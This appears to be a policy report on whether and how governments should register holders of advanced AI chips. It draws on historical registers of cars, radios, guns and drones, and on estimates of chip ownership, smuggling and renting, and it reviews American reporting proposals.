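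Registration might deter people from adopting a useful technology. A small deterrent matters most while growth is fast, because each lost buyer also leaves one fewer neighbour for others to learn from. If registration had cut the growth of American car ownership from 46% to 40% a year after 1903, there would have been about a quarter fewer cars by 1910. There is little sign that registration slowed growth. Car numbers grew fourteenfold in those seven years as state after state opened a register, although they might have grown faster without it. A fee or a form also matters little to someone buying a $34,000 chip. Firms that want to keep their plans secret may worry more about who can see the register.

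Early rules can favour established firms too. Suppose reporting costs every owner $1 million a year in staff, audits and legal advice. An owner of 100,000 chips would pay $10 a chip, while an owner of 1,000 would pay $1,000, about 3% of the price of an H100. Incumbents might therefore welcome a burdensome register, and they are likely to have the most influence over early rules because few others yet understand the technology. Exempting small owners reduces this problem, but gives firms near the threshold a reason to stay below it or split their holdings.

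Experience since 1980 offers some further support for waiting. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that campaigners for regulation often fail in their first attempt or two, but that as more people use a product, it becomes harder to argue that its harms are too small to matter, and engineers show that controls are affordable. But the article accepts that catching up works only if the environment can tolerate the delay without sudden or irreversible damage. It also finds that risks are harder to manage when they come from broad, poorly defined capabilities. AI chips seem to provide capabilities of this kind, so waiting might not bring the clear knowledge that would justify the delay.

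The dilemma is also weaker for registers than for most other controls. In 1901 New York's legislators could justify identifying drivers because speeding was already a familiar harm, and they did not need to predict later harms such as lead pollution. The list they made could still serve purposes that nobody had foreseen. Officials can make a similar case for recording chips if they point to smuggling, which is already happening, rather than harms that may never occur. But a register's flexibility also worries owners, because a government can use their names for purposes they never agreed to.

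### Registers that governments can correct or close

Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct suggests a compromise, in which a government opens a register early but designs it so that officials can change it cheaply or close it. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money and that, while a technology is new, nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. He also points out that every decision closes some options and opens others, so the advice to keep options open helps little unless someone can predict which ones will be useful. These objections are weaker when the design is cheap and the likely mistakes are known from older registers.

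A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Britain's Motor Car Act and Wireless Telegraphy Act both had expiry dates, but car registration and radio licensing continued after them. With a sunset clause, those who want to keep a register have to argue for it, and by then they should have evidence of what it has done. But the clause can end a register that nearly everyone supports, as happened to the American list of chemical sites in 2023. A short automatic extension would reduce that risk by giving legislators more time to vote.

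The law should also say what happens to the records after expiry. If officials keep them, owners have little reason to believe the register has really ended. If officials destroy them, as Canada did with its long-gun records, a later government has to start again, with more unregistered items already in owners' hands. Sealing the records for a few years, with access only by court order, might satisfy some people on both sides, but owners who distrust the government may doubt that it will keep them sealed.

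Thresholds need a way to change without a new law each time. American computer thresholds rose repeatedly in the 1990s but still lagged behind the market, and a separate inspection rule stayed fixed in statute until Congress relaxed it. Legislators could let a regulator revise the threshold every year, within stated limits and with published reasons. Without limits, a regulator might exempt too many firms under pressure from industry or extend the duty to people whom the legislature never meant to cover. The law should also grant this power explicitly, since a court struck down the FAA's drone rule for hobbyists because the agency lacked the authority to make it.

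Being able to revise the rules later also weakens the argument for waiting until the system is better. In the chip example, if two years of preparation allowed sellers to record 99% of new units instead of 95%, a register that opened late would miss 2.1 million units by year five, compared with 3.4 million for one that opened early and stayed at 95%. But a register that opened early and raised its sellers' standard to 99% in year two would miss only 0.9 million. Waiting makes sense mainly if an early start would make the improvement harder, for example by locking officials into a bad database or turning owners against registration.

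The most cautious design would require nothing of owners at first. Manufacturers and sellers would record each unit's serial number and first buyer, and the government could decide later whether owners must report resales. American police already trace guns this way, from the maker to the dealer who first sold them, without a national register of ordinary gun owners. Few companies manufacture AI chips, and one of them, Taiwan's TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading-edge ones. If the records prove useless, the government can stop collecting them, and no owner will have had to fill in a form.

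First-sale records would go out of date as chips changed hands, but rapid growth would hide much of the problem. Suppose sellers record 95% of new chips and a fifth of recorded chips pass to an unrecorded owner each year. While computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, the records would name the right owner for about 80% of it, well above the 50% assumed on opening day in the earlier example. If growth stopped, that figure would gradually fall to just under half. The best time to ask owners to confirm their entries would therefore be while sales are growing quickly, when most chips are still with their first buyers.

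## When do owners regard a register as legitimate?

The share of existing owners who come forward when a register opens depends partly on whether they think the state has the right to ask. "Legitimate" can mean three things here. It can mean that officials had the legal power to create the register, which courts decide. It can mean that most people support the register, which polls and votes can show. It can also mean that owners are willing to comply, whatever the courts and the public think.

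A register can have one kind of legitimacy without the others. Hundreds of thousands of hobbyists registered their drones before a court ruled that the FAA lacked the authority to require it. Canada's long-gun law survived a court challenge, but Parliament later abolished the register. New York's elected legislators voted to register many semi-automatic rifles, but the register probably missed a large share of them.

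### Why people obey without being forced

Governments cannot check on everyone who owes them taxes or information, so they rely on most people to cooperate. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, calls this cooperation quasi-voluntary compliance. The law requires it, but people comply largely because they trust the government and feel they ought to. Levi considers a government trustworthy if it keeps its promises, makes decisions fairly and punishes those who leave the burden to others.

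*Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, by Levi, Sacks and Tyler, defines legitimacy as popular acceptance of officials' right to govern. People who see a government as neither trustworthy nor legitimate will comply only under threat. Those who only trust it will comply if they expect it to make others comply too. Those who also regard it as legitimate will comply even without that assurance.

Some of Levi's evidence comes from military service in the world wars. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers, while French speakers resisted. The federal government had broken promises about bilingual education, and French speakers reasonably feared that officers would give orders only in English. They also thought conscription was justified only to defend Canada against invasion. Levi, Sacks and Tyler later used Afrobarometer surveys of African countries to show that people who found their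 government competent and fair were more willing to pay tax. But the surveys did not record whether they paid, and Levi accepts that the three conditions would be extremely hard to test by experiment.

The psychologist Tom Tyler places more weight on how officials treat people. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, explain that people judge a procedure by whether they had a say, whether the decision-maker was neutral, and whether officials showed respect and seemed to have good motives. When a procedure does well on these points, people are more likely to feel they should obey, even if they dislike the decision. Threats work only while somebody is watching, and can weaken people's existing sense of duty.

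In a 1990 study that *Obeying the Law in America* summarises, Tyler compared fear of punishment with views on legitimacy and morality, and found that both legitimacy and morality influenced whether people obeyed everyday laws. Later work on policing, which Tyler and Mentovich cite, found that values had a stronger influence than the perceived risk of punishment. Studies that follow the same people over time support the links from fair treatment to legitimacy and from legitimacy to compliance, but don't reliably show that fair treatment has a separate effect. None of this research is about ownership registers. It gives reasons to expect that fair treatment would raise compliance with one, but doesn't show by how much.

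### What changes as ownership spreads

Legal authority depends least on how many people own something, because a legislature can usually give officials the power they need at any time. But a rule that applies to only a few owners may seem to single them out, as early motorists complained when cities made them display numbers.

Public approval of a register can fall as ownership grows, because fewer voters can support it without having to register themselves. *On Gun Registration, the NRA, Adolf Hitler, and Nazi Gun Laws* (Harcourt, 2004) cites estimates that 35% to 50% of American households had a gun, and puts the membership of the National Rifle Association (NRA) at more than 3.5 million. It also cites a finding that about 57% of Americans expected handgun registration to lead to confiscation. That figure indicates how many people would need reassurance, but not how many opposed registration,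 since some people may expect confiscation and welcome it.

Votes in Switzerland, where gun ownership is common, suggest that the terms of registration matter as well as the number of owners. In 2011 about 56% of voters rejected a proposal that included a national gun register. In 2019 about 64% accepted tighter gun rules, which required owners of some semi-automatic weapons to report any that were not yet on a cantonal register. Switzerland could have lost its place in Europe's passport-free travel area if voters had rejected the 2019 rules. Both votes also covered other measures, so neither measured support for registration alone.

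Willingness to comply probably changes most. Tyler and Mentovich argue that threats work poorly against behaviour that is widespread and hard to observe, and that people are more likely to dispute laws against things they don't see as wrong. Owning a rifle or a CB radio became normal in many places long before officials tried to enforce a register. Levi thinks many people need assurance that officials will catch those who don't register, and this is harder to give when there are a million owners.

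Early owners are easier to reach and to bargain with, as New York showed when it protected motorists from local bans. But the state loses this advantage if it offers owners nothing, and it can still make a good offer once there are many owners. Officials who set up a register late can also draw on trust they have built through other dealings with owners. In New Zealand, Swinton put the relationship between police and gun owners first among six issues that would decide whether the 2019 reforms worked.

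### Do lists lead to seizure?

Owners who fear confiscation may think that a register makes a ban more likely, or that it makes a ban harder to escape. The second fear is enough to keep a self-interested owner from registering. Suppose someone has a rifle worth $1,000 and sees a 5% chance that the government will one day ban it without compensation. If police would certainly collect a registered rifle and never find an unregistered one, registering has an expected cost of $50. If the owner also sees a 1% chance of a $2,000 fine for not registering, the expected cost of not registering is only $20. A believable promise to pay the rifle's full value would eliminate the $50 cost, but it would not satisfy an owner who wants to keep the gun.

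Britain already recorded each lawful handgun on its owner's police certificate when a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane in 1996. Parliament banned larger-calibre handguns the next year and soon extended the ban to small-calibre ones. Owners in England, Wales and Scotland surrendered 162,198 handguns, according to Hansard (1999). Reuter and Mouzos (2003) report that the government paid about £90 million in compensation, or roughly £555 per handgun, and spent another £8 million on administration. Police could compare the handguns each owner surrendered with those listed on the certificate, and follow up on any that were missing.

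New Zealand's police had no register of most of the guns that Parliament banned in 2019. After the buyback, owners may still have had almost none of the banned guns or nearly 180,000, depending on which police estimate is right. According to the *Auditor-General's overview*, the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research concluded that even a large investment would not produce a reliable estimate. Import records did not use the same categories as the ban, and owners could easily turn a lawful gun into a prohibited one by changing its parts. A register would therefore have only partly solved the problem unless it also recorded those parts.

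The auditors found that police ran the local collection events well. Police held them in places such as community halls and stadiums, and offered to collect guns from people's homes. Good treatment may have encouraged people to take part, but it did not help officials identify who had stayed away.

These two cases strongly support the fear that a list makes a ban easier to enforce, as does Britain's closure of amateur radio in 1914. They give much less support to the idea that registers cause bans. Both bans followed massacres, and New Zealand's owners lost the right to keep their guns even though most of those guns weren't on any list. Governments have also registered cars for more than a century without any general confiscation. Still, a government with a list might pass a ban it would otherwise think unenforceable, and two countries are too few to rule that out.

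### The gun records of 1930s Germany

Harcourt finds much wrong with the argument, often made by American opponents of registration, that Hitler used gun registers to disarm Germany before the Holocaust. Newspapers have repeatedly printed a quotation in which Hitler praises full gun registration, but nobody has found its source and it is probably fake. Germany's democratic government, the Weimar Republic, had banned private guns in 1919 and replaced the ban with a strict licensing system in 1928. The Nazi law of March 1938 loosened the rules on acquiring and carrying guns for most Germans. It also barred Jews from making firearms, and about eight months later the regime banned them from having any weapons.

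*Arms in the Hands of Jews Are a Danger to Public Safety* (Halbrook 2009) focuses on how police disarmed Jews. Halbrook is a lawyer who argues for gun rights, and Harcourt warns against relying entirely on his account, but Halbrook cites police records. A 1931 decree let German states make owners register their guns, and let police confiscate the guns if public order required it. In October 1938 Berlin police arrested Alfred Flatow, a Jewish gymnast who had won gold at the 1896 Olympics, for having a revolver, two pocket pistols and some hand weapons. Flatow, who later died in a concentration camp, had registered them in January 1932, according to the arrest report. A report on Julius Gold, whom police arrested the same day, also includes the date he registered his pistol.

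Harcourt and Halbrook can both be right on these points, since the Nazis could relax the law for most Germans while using old records against Jews. A 1968 Library of Congress study, which concentrated on the occupied countries, found no reference to Germans using registration lists to collect guns. The Berlin reports are good evidence that police used such records in at least two cases, but they don't show how many other guns police found this way, or that Jewish owners would have kept their guns without the lists. Police had searched Jewish neighbourhoods for weapons in 1933, and from July 1938 Jews had to register themselves with the authorities. Halbrook's broader argument, that disarmament helped make genocide possible, also depends on whether a small, isolated minority could have resisted effectively, which we can't determine from gun records.

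Officials had foreseen part of the danger. In early 1932 the national interior ministry told the German states to store their lists securely so that they could not "fall into the hands of radical elements" during local disturbances. It recommended keeping them in district offices rather than local police stations. A year later the Nazis controlled the government and could consult the lists wherever they were stored. Secure storage protects a register from burglars and rioters, but the only sure protection against a hostile government is never to collect the information or to destroy it in time.

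The fear influenced American law even before the United States entered the war. When Congress let the president requisition property for defence in 1941, it barred officials from using that power to requisition or register privately owned guns.

### When registering means confessing

A register can also lack legal authority because it makes owners incriminate themselves. Under the National Firearms Act as it stood in the 1960s, anyone with a machine gun, a short-barrelled shotgun or another listed weapon had to register it, unless they had made, imported or acquired it in line with the Act's other rules. The duty therefore fell mainly on people who had already broken the law. They had to either give the government evidence against themselves or commit another crime by not registering.

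Miles Haynes pleaded guilty to possessing an unregistered firearm after a lower court rejected his objection under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in his favour by seven votes to one. It found that registering would have created a "real and appreciable" risk of prosecution, and that anyone who properly claimed the Fifth Amendment privilege had a complete defence.

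The Court stopped short of striking down the registration requirement altogether, because it also covered a few innocent people, such as someone who found an abandoned gun, and it said Congress could still regulate and tax firearms. It also distinguished the gun rules from ordinary regulation, in which the government asks a broad group of people for information that rarely points to a crime. A general car register is ordinary regulation in this sense, since owning a car is lawful and most owners have no crime to reveal.

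Congress rewrote the law the same year. The new law covered every private owner of the listed weapons and made anyone transferring a weapon register it to the recipient. Manufacturers and importers had to register those they made or imported. Existing owners had thirty days to register, and prosecutors could not use their filings as evidence against them for earlier or simultaneous offences. In 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new law in *United States v. Freed*, a case about unregistered hand grenades. The Court noted that the recipient of a weapon no longer had to make an incriminating statement, and that the tax authorities did not in practice share the records with other agencies. It refused to extend the privilege against self-incrimination to crimes an owner might commit in the future.

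Moving the duty to register to makers and sellers solved the legal problem partly by giving up on registering some of the weapons people already owned. After the thirty-day amnesty, someone who already had an unregistered weapon could no longer register it and had good reason to keep it hidden. A government that expects many owners to have broken earlier rules could offer a longer amnesty, but if it repeats the offer too often, owners may wait for the next one.

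### Leaks and uses nobody agreed to

Even owners who trust the government may doubt that it can keep a list secret. In December 2019 New Zealand's police took the online system for the gun buyback offline after a dealer found that he could see other owners' personal details. SAP, which supplied the system, said it had mistakenly given some dealers the wrong access rights. A leaked list of gun owners could help burglars choose which houses to rob, so owners who came forward as the law required faced a risk they could have avoided by staying silent.

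The leak came from a system that dealers needed to use, and a register that relies on sellers to record each transfer has the same weakness. Officials can reduce the risk by letting sellers add entries without being able to search anyone else's. They can also keep names separate from the descriptions of objects and record every search, though this slows down police who have a good reason to search.

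New uses are a different problem, because the people looking at the records may be doing so lawfully. Before 1968 the federal government shared its gun registrations with state and local officials, who could use them to prosecute the owner. The U.S. Code's *Restrictive use of information* now bars direct or indirect use of this information as evidence against the owner for offences committed up to the time of filing, except when the owner gave false information. Owners can enforce a rule like this in court, which makes it stronger than a minister's assurance. But a later legislature can repeal it after officials have already collected the names.

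### Which conditions does the evidence support?

The legal conditions have the clearest support. Officials need explicit authority before they open a register, and should not require owners to confess to a crime. The drone and machine-gun cases show that a court may otherwise excuse the people the register is meant to cover. Limits on how officials may use the information should also be in force before anyone registers, because owners can't take back what they have told the state.

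The evidence on owners' attitudes is weaker but consistent. Owners seem more willing to register when officials can explain how the object might harm others and when registration brings them something they value. Compensation can make the threat of a later ban more bearable, but it can't replace something an owner regards as a right. Owners also need to see that others are complying, which is easiest when people use the object in public. If the object is kept out of sight, showing compliance may require inspections that owners resent.

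Most of these conditions can be met at any stage of a technology's spread. Registering owners early mainly makes it easier to offer them a bargain and to show them that the rules apply to everyone.

### Companies and states as owners

Registering companies raises fewer concerns about personal liberty than registering individuals. American courts don't let a company claim the privilege against self-incrimination, and the restriction on using gun registrations as evidence protects only a "natural person", meaning a human being. Employees may still have reason to fear registration. The gun law that Haynes challenged required a company to give the name and home address of an executive officer, and a very small firm's records are in effect one person's.

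The public may also regard a register as more legitimate if it burdens manufacturers and large firms but leaves households alone. Tyler and Mentovich argue that people probably see rules for food producers as more legitimate than rules for individual eaters. But large companies can organise against a register at any stage, even if there are only five of them, so they can be hard to regulate before ownership spreads. They may worry less about losing their property than about competitors learning how much equipment they have, or thieves and saboteurs learning where it is. Strict confidentiality would largely address these worries, and a company that expects its rivals to register too has less reason to object.

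Governments are harder to include because they write the rules. The U.S. Code's *Registration of firearms* excludes weapons that the federal government possesses or controls from the American gun registry. A national register of AI chips could easily have the same gap, with the armed forces and intelligence agencies exempt. That exemption might be reasonable if the register is meant to trace stolen chips, but not if it is meant to show other countries how much computing power a government controls.

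Countries fear that a register will lead to attack rather than seizure, since a list of important sites could be used as a list of targets. Levi's condition that others must also comply is especially hard to meet between countries, because no higher authority can reliably punish a powerful government that hides its holdings. A state is unlikely to declare everything it has unless it can check that its rivals have done the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through declarations and inspections that apply to every member.

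## Who holds advanced AI chips now, and how fast are they spreading?

Chip designers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 million to 16 million were running by then, because installation can take weeks or months. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the stock to roughly triple again that year, and its November figures show 2.6-fold growth over a year. At those rates, the 20 million would grow to between 52 million and 60 million by the end of 2026.

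AI chips are therefore still at an early stage, judged by how much of the eventual stock already exists. All the chips sold by the end of 2025 would make up little more than a third of the stock at the end of 2026. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing quickly after 2026. Even if spending levelled off, the stock could keep growing for years, because each year's purchases would add to it and newer chips do more for the same money.

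### Estimates from company accounts

Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers mainly by dividing each designer's revenue by estimated chip prices. The high end of a typical estimate is about twice the low end. Epoch is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, which discloses a good deal to investors, and least confident in those for Amazon's in-house chips.

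Dividing these totals among owners requires further assumptions. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers split that half using financial analysts' estimates, then compare the results with what each company spends on equipment and buildings. Meta, for example, bought about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre products in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's products would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget. This seemed unlikely, so the researchers raised Meta's share to about 13%.

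CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, publishes its electrical capacity. Converting that capacity into a number of chips suggests that they should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. The totals for large companies are probably about right, but the method works poorly for private firms that publish no accounts.

### Five companies and everyone else

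The table shows who owned the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | about 9.2 million | 46% |
| Chinese companies, lawful purchases only | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |
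| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | 17% |

Ownership became more concentrated as the stock grew. The five largest companies' share had been only 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That trend may have reversed since. Nvidia said other customers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

Much of the last row probably belongs to neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. There are at least dozens, most of them small. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. The row also includes ordinary businesses, research laboratories and carmakers such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Judged by the number of owners, registration would still be early if officials only need to reach the companies with most of the computing power, but it may already be late if they need to reach every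 owner.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better methods of training a model across several sites could let groups of about 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together. Small holders could therefore matter, but an owner with 5,000 H100s has 0.025% of the world's total, too little to show up in estimates like these.

Epoch AI has no separate figure for governments. Nvidia earned 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States support to build up their own countries' computing power. Companies seem to own most of these projects, but some governments have large systems of their own. The US Department of Energy announced nine supercomputers in late 2025, including one with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.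 Any chips that armed forces or intelligence agencies bought would mostly be in the table's last row, combined with those of other buyers.

Chips are also spread unevenly among countries. Customs records suggest that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. China's share is higher here than in the table, which leaves out smuggled chips and covers a shorter period. An owner's nationality doesn't reliably show where its chips are, because American cloud companies often build data centres abroad.

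### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components, TSMC produces the silicon wafers with the chips' circuits, then attaches the finished pieces to fast memory in a single package. Nvidia often sells the packaged chips to a server maker, which is the start of the resale chain that Tavenner describes.

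Somebody knows who holds a chip at nearly every step, but the records belong to different companies.

| Step | Who has a record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | TSMC and the designer | Very little |
| First sale | The designer | The final owner, if a server maker is the buyer |
| Onward sales | Each distributor or reseller | Everything before and after its own sale |
| Installation | The data centre's operator | Where a chip goes if the operator sells it |
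| Rental | The company renting out the chips | The user, if the customer rents them to someone else |

Even Nvidia seems to rely partly on estimates. It records revenue when it delivers to its first customer, so when it tells investors how much the big cloud companies buy, it is probably estimating how many of the chips it sold to server makers will end up with those companies.

AI chips have few sellers only at the top of the supply chain. In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group, put Nvidia and AMD's combined share of the high-end AI chip market above 95%. Most other designers kept their chips and sold access to them over the internet. The spread of AI chips looks much further along when distributors and resellers are counted too.

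In-house chips have passed through fewer companies before reaching their owners. The chip company Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs, and Google uses them for its own work or rents out their computing power. Until recently, the two companies' records should have covered nearly all TPUs. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, or about half that of Google's whole TPU fleet at the end of 2025. But some of the new TPUs may belong to other companies, because Broadcom planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026.

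China's Huawei is the main designer whose chips don't appear in any American company's sales records. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* puts its expected capacity for 2026 at 750,000 chips, fewer than the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026)). Its chips are also weaker, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of advanced memory could keep its output at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI. For now, a register without Huawei's chips would omit little of the world's computing power but a large part of China's.

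These figures cover only dedicated AI chips, not the graphics cards that gamers and designers buy, some of which can also run AI models. The two categories overlap. CoreWeave had 17,000 processors at the end of 2022, and their low power use suggests that they included RTX cards, a line Nvidia also sells for personal computers. Products other than data-centre equipment brought in about 12% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. A gaming card costs far less than an AI chip, so that 12% probably came from many more buyers than the other 88%.

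### Resale and retirement

The second-hand market for AI chips must still be small compared with the total stock. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old by the end of the year, and most of that was presumably still with its first operator. By this measure, AI chips are still at an early stage of their spread, but this will become less true as the chips from the boom years age.

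Some of the best evidence on resale comes from China, where people can legally sell chips that the United States does not allow companies to export there. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for such chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for whole servers and 400 for single cards. The listings together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and two sellers can advertise the same chips. Many of the chips may also have been new, so the listings are weak evidence of how often owners sell used ones.

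AI chips generally last several years, and Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. For individual owners, it sometimes has to guess how many chips have been retired. It assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 processors during 2023 but will retire none in 2026, because customers still want older chips. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which gave owners a good reason to keep old chips running.

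A company that retires a chip can scrap it, keep it for spare parts or sell it. A lower fleet count does not show which. If the company sells the chip to a buyer who publishes nothing, the public can no longer trace it.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a central estimate of 466,000 for 2024 and 2025. The plausible range is 211,000 to 1.09 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China.

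The researchers used two methods. They first added up the chips in criminal cases and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth up to $2.5 billion. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may not have gone to China. Courts had not ruled on most of the allegations when the estimate came out in April 2026.

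To account for undetected smuggling, the researchers assumed that investigators and reporters detect between 10% and 80% of it, with a middle value of 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Their other method, which multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the amount each sells, gave a central estimate of 700,000.

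Other estimates are similar. Researchers at CNAS put the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. The estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's second method borrows heavily from CNAS's work, so an error by CNAS could have affected all three.

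Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers a gap this large consistent with smuggling, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

Smuggled chips are a small part of the world's stock, but they come from the part that is hardest to trace. Epoch AI assumes that none came from CoreWeave, xAI or the largest cloud companies. If so, they belong in the last row of the ownership table and make up about a fifth of the chips in that row.

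### Owners, operators and renters

A chip's owner has legal title to it, its operator runs it in a data centre, and its renter decides what it computes. Google fills all three roles for much of its fleet. In other cases the roles are split between separate companies, and a government may most want to find the renter.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers used in December 2025.

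| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Plausible range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI |

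OpenAI and Anthropic together used nearly half of the five developers' computing power but owned very little of it. A complete and accurate list of owners could therefore have left out these two leading AI developers almost entirely.

The user of a chip can also change while its owner stays the same. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI now lists xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, as its owner and Anthropic as its user. A register of owners and addresses would not have shown that one of the owner's competitors was now using the chips.

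Renting can have several layers. Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership. Officials who asked the neocloud who was using its chips would get Microsoft's name and then have to ask Microsoft who its customers were. Legal ownership can also be unclear. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2, and technology companies often share ownership of a data centre with investors through a company set up for that project. In such cases Epoch AI names the technology company, to show who controls the chips, but a legal register might have to name the project company.

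As of early 2026, American rules generally let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is one of Oracle's cloud customers. A register could correctly list a chip as American-owned and located outside China while a Chinese company was using it.

The largest renters are fairly stable. OpenAI, for example, reportedly rents most of its computing power on multi-year contracts. Small renters may come and go within a day. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, so many more people can afford to use one than to own one. Developers' publications about their models rarely help identify who uses which chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) found that few developers of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform said what hardware they had used for training.

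## What registers of AI chip holders have been proposed or enacted?

No government appears to keep a general register of who owns AI chips. The United States came closest with an October 2023 executive order that made owners report their largest clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. American policy has since focused on the narrower question of where exported chips are.

### The first proposals

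Researchers first proposed chip registers as a way to enforce limits on AI training. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how officials could check whether anyone had trained a larger model than the rules allowed. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were running, and developers would keep records that explained those copies. Officials would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock, since inspectors can't check copies saved by chips they don't know about.

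*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, proposed a chip register as a measure in its own right. Every advanced chip would have a unique identifier, and makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. The register was meant to exclude small-scale and consumer computing. In the same year, Convergence Analysis studied a US-only version, which would benefit from the small number of chip designers.

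In 2024, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called for the United States to register large clusters of AI chips. A register of clusters needs far fewer entries than a register of chips, and the sites are hard to move. But an owner can avoid registration by dividing chips among several buildings, and officials can't use the register to track a chip after it leaves the site.

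### What the American government tried

Between 2023 and 2025 the Biden administration issued or proposed four measures that would have collected some of this information.

| Measure | What officials would learn | Who would report | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Existence, location and computing power of large clusters | Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one | 10^20 operations a second, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second |
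| Proposed cluster rule, September 2024 | Similar details, every quarter | American companies and individuals | The same speed, with links faster than 300 gigabits a second |
| Proposed cloud rule, January 2024 | Foreign customers' identities and some of their large training runs | American cloud companies, with checks by their foreign resellers | None for identity checks |
| Chip export rule, January 2025 | Where large exports went | Exporters and approved data-centre operators | Orders above roughly 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, for most countries |

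Few if any clusters in October 2023 were large enough to meet the order's cluster threshold, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers, and the order did not specify which to use. A cluster would have needed about 100,000 H100s to meet the threshold with 16-bit numbers, or 50,000 with 8-bit numbers.

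The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey and then proposed quarterly reports, which it expected to affect no more than 15 companies. Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order still showed that such reporting is administratively workable. That is probably true for a dozen or so very large companies, but the order provides little evidence about the thousands of smaller holders. A register that rests on a president's order is also easy to end. The Commerce Department lost the basis for its reports in a day, whereas Canada's government needed an Act of Parliament to end its long-gun register.

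The cloud rule dealt with customers who rent chips. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The American companies would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule did not cover American customers, so it would not have identified OpenAI or Anthropic as users of rented chips. It too was unfinished when the administration left office.

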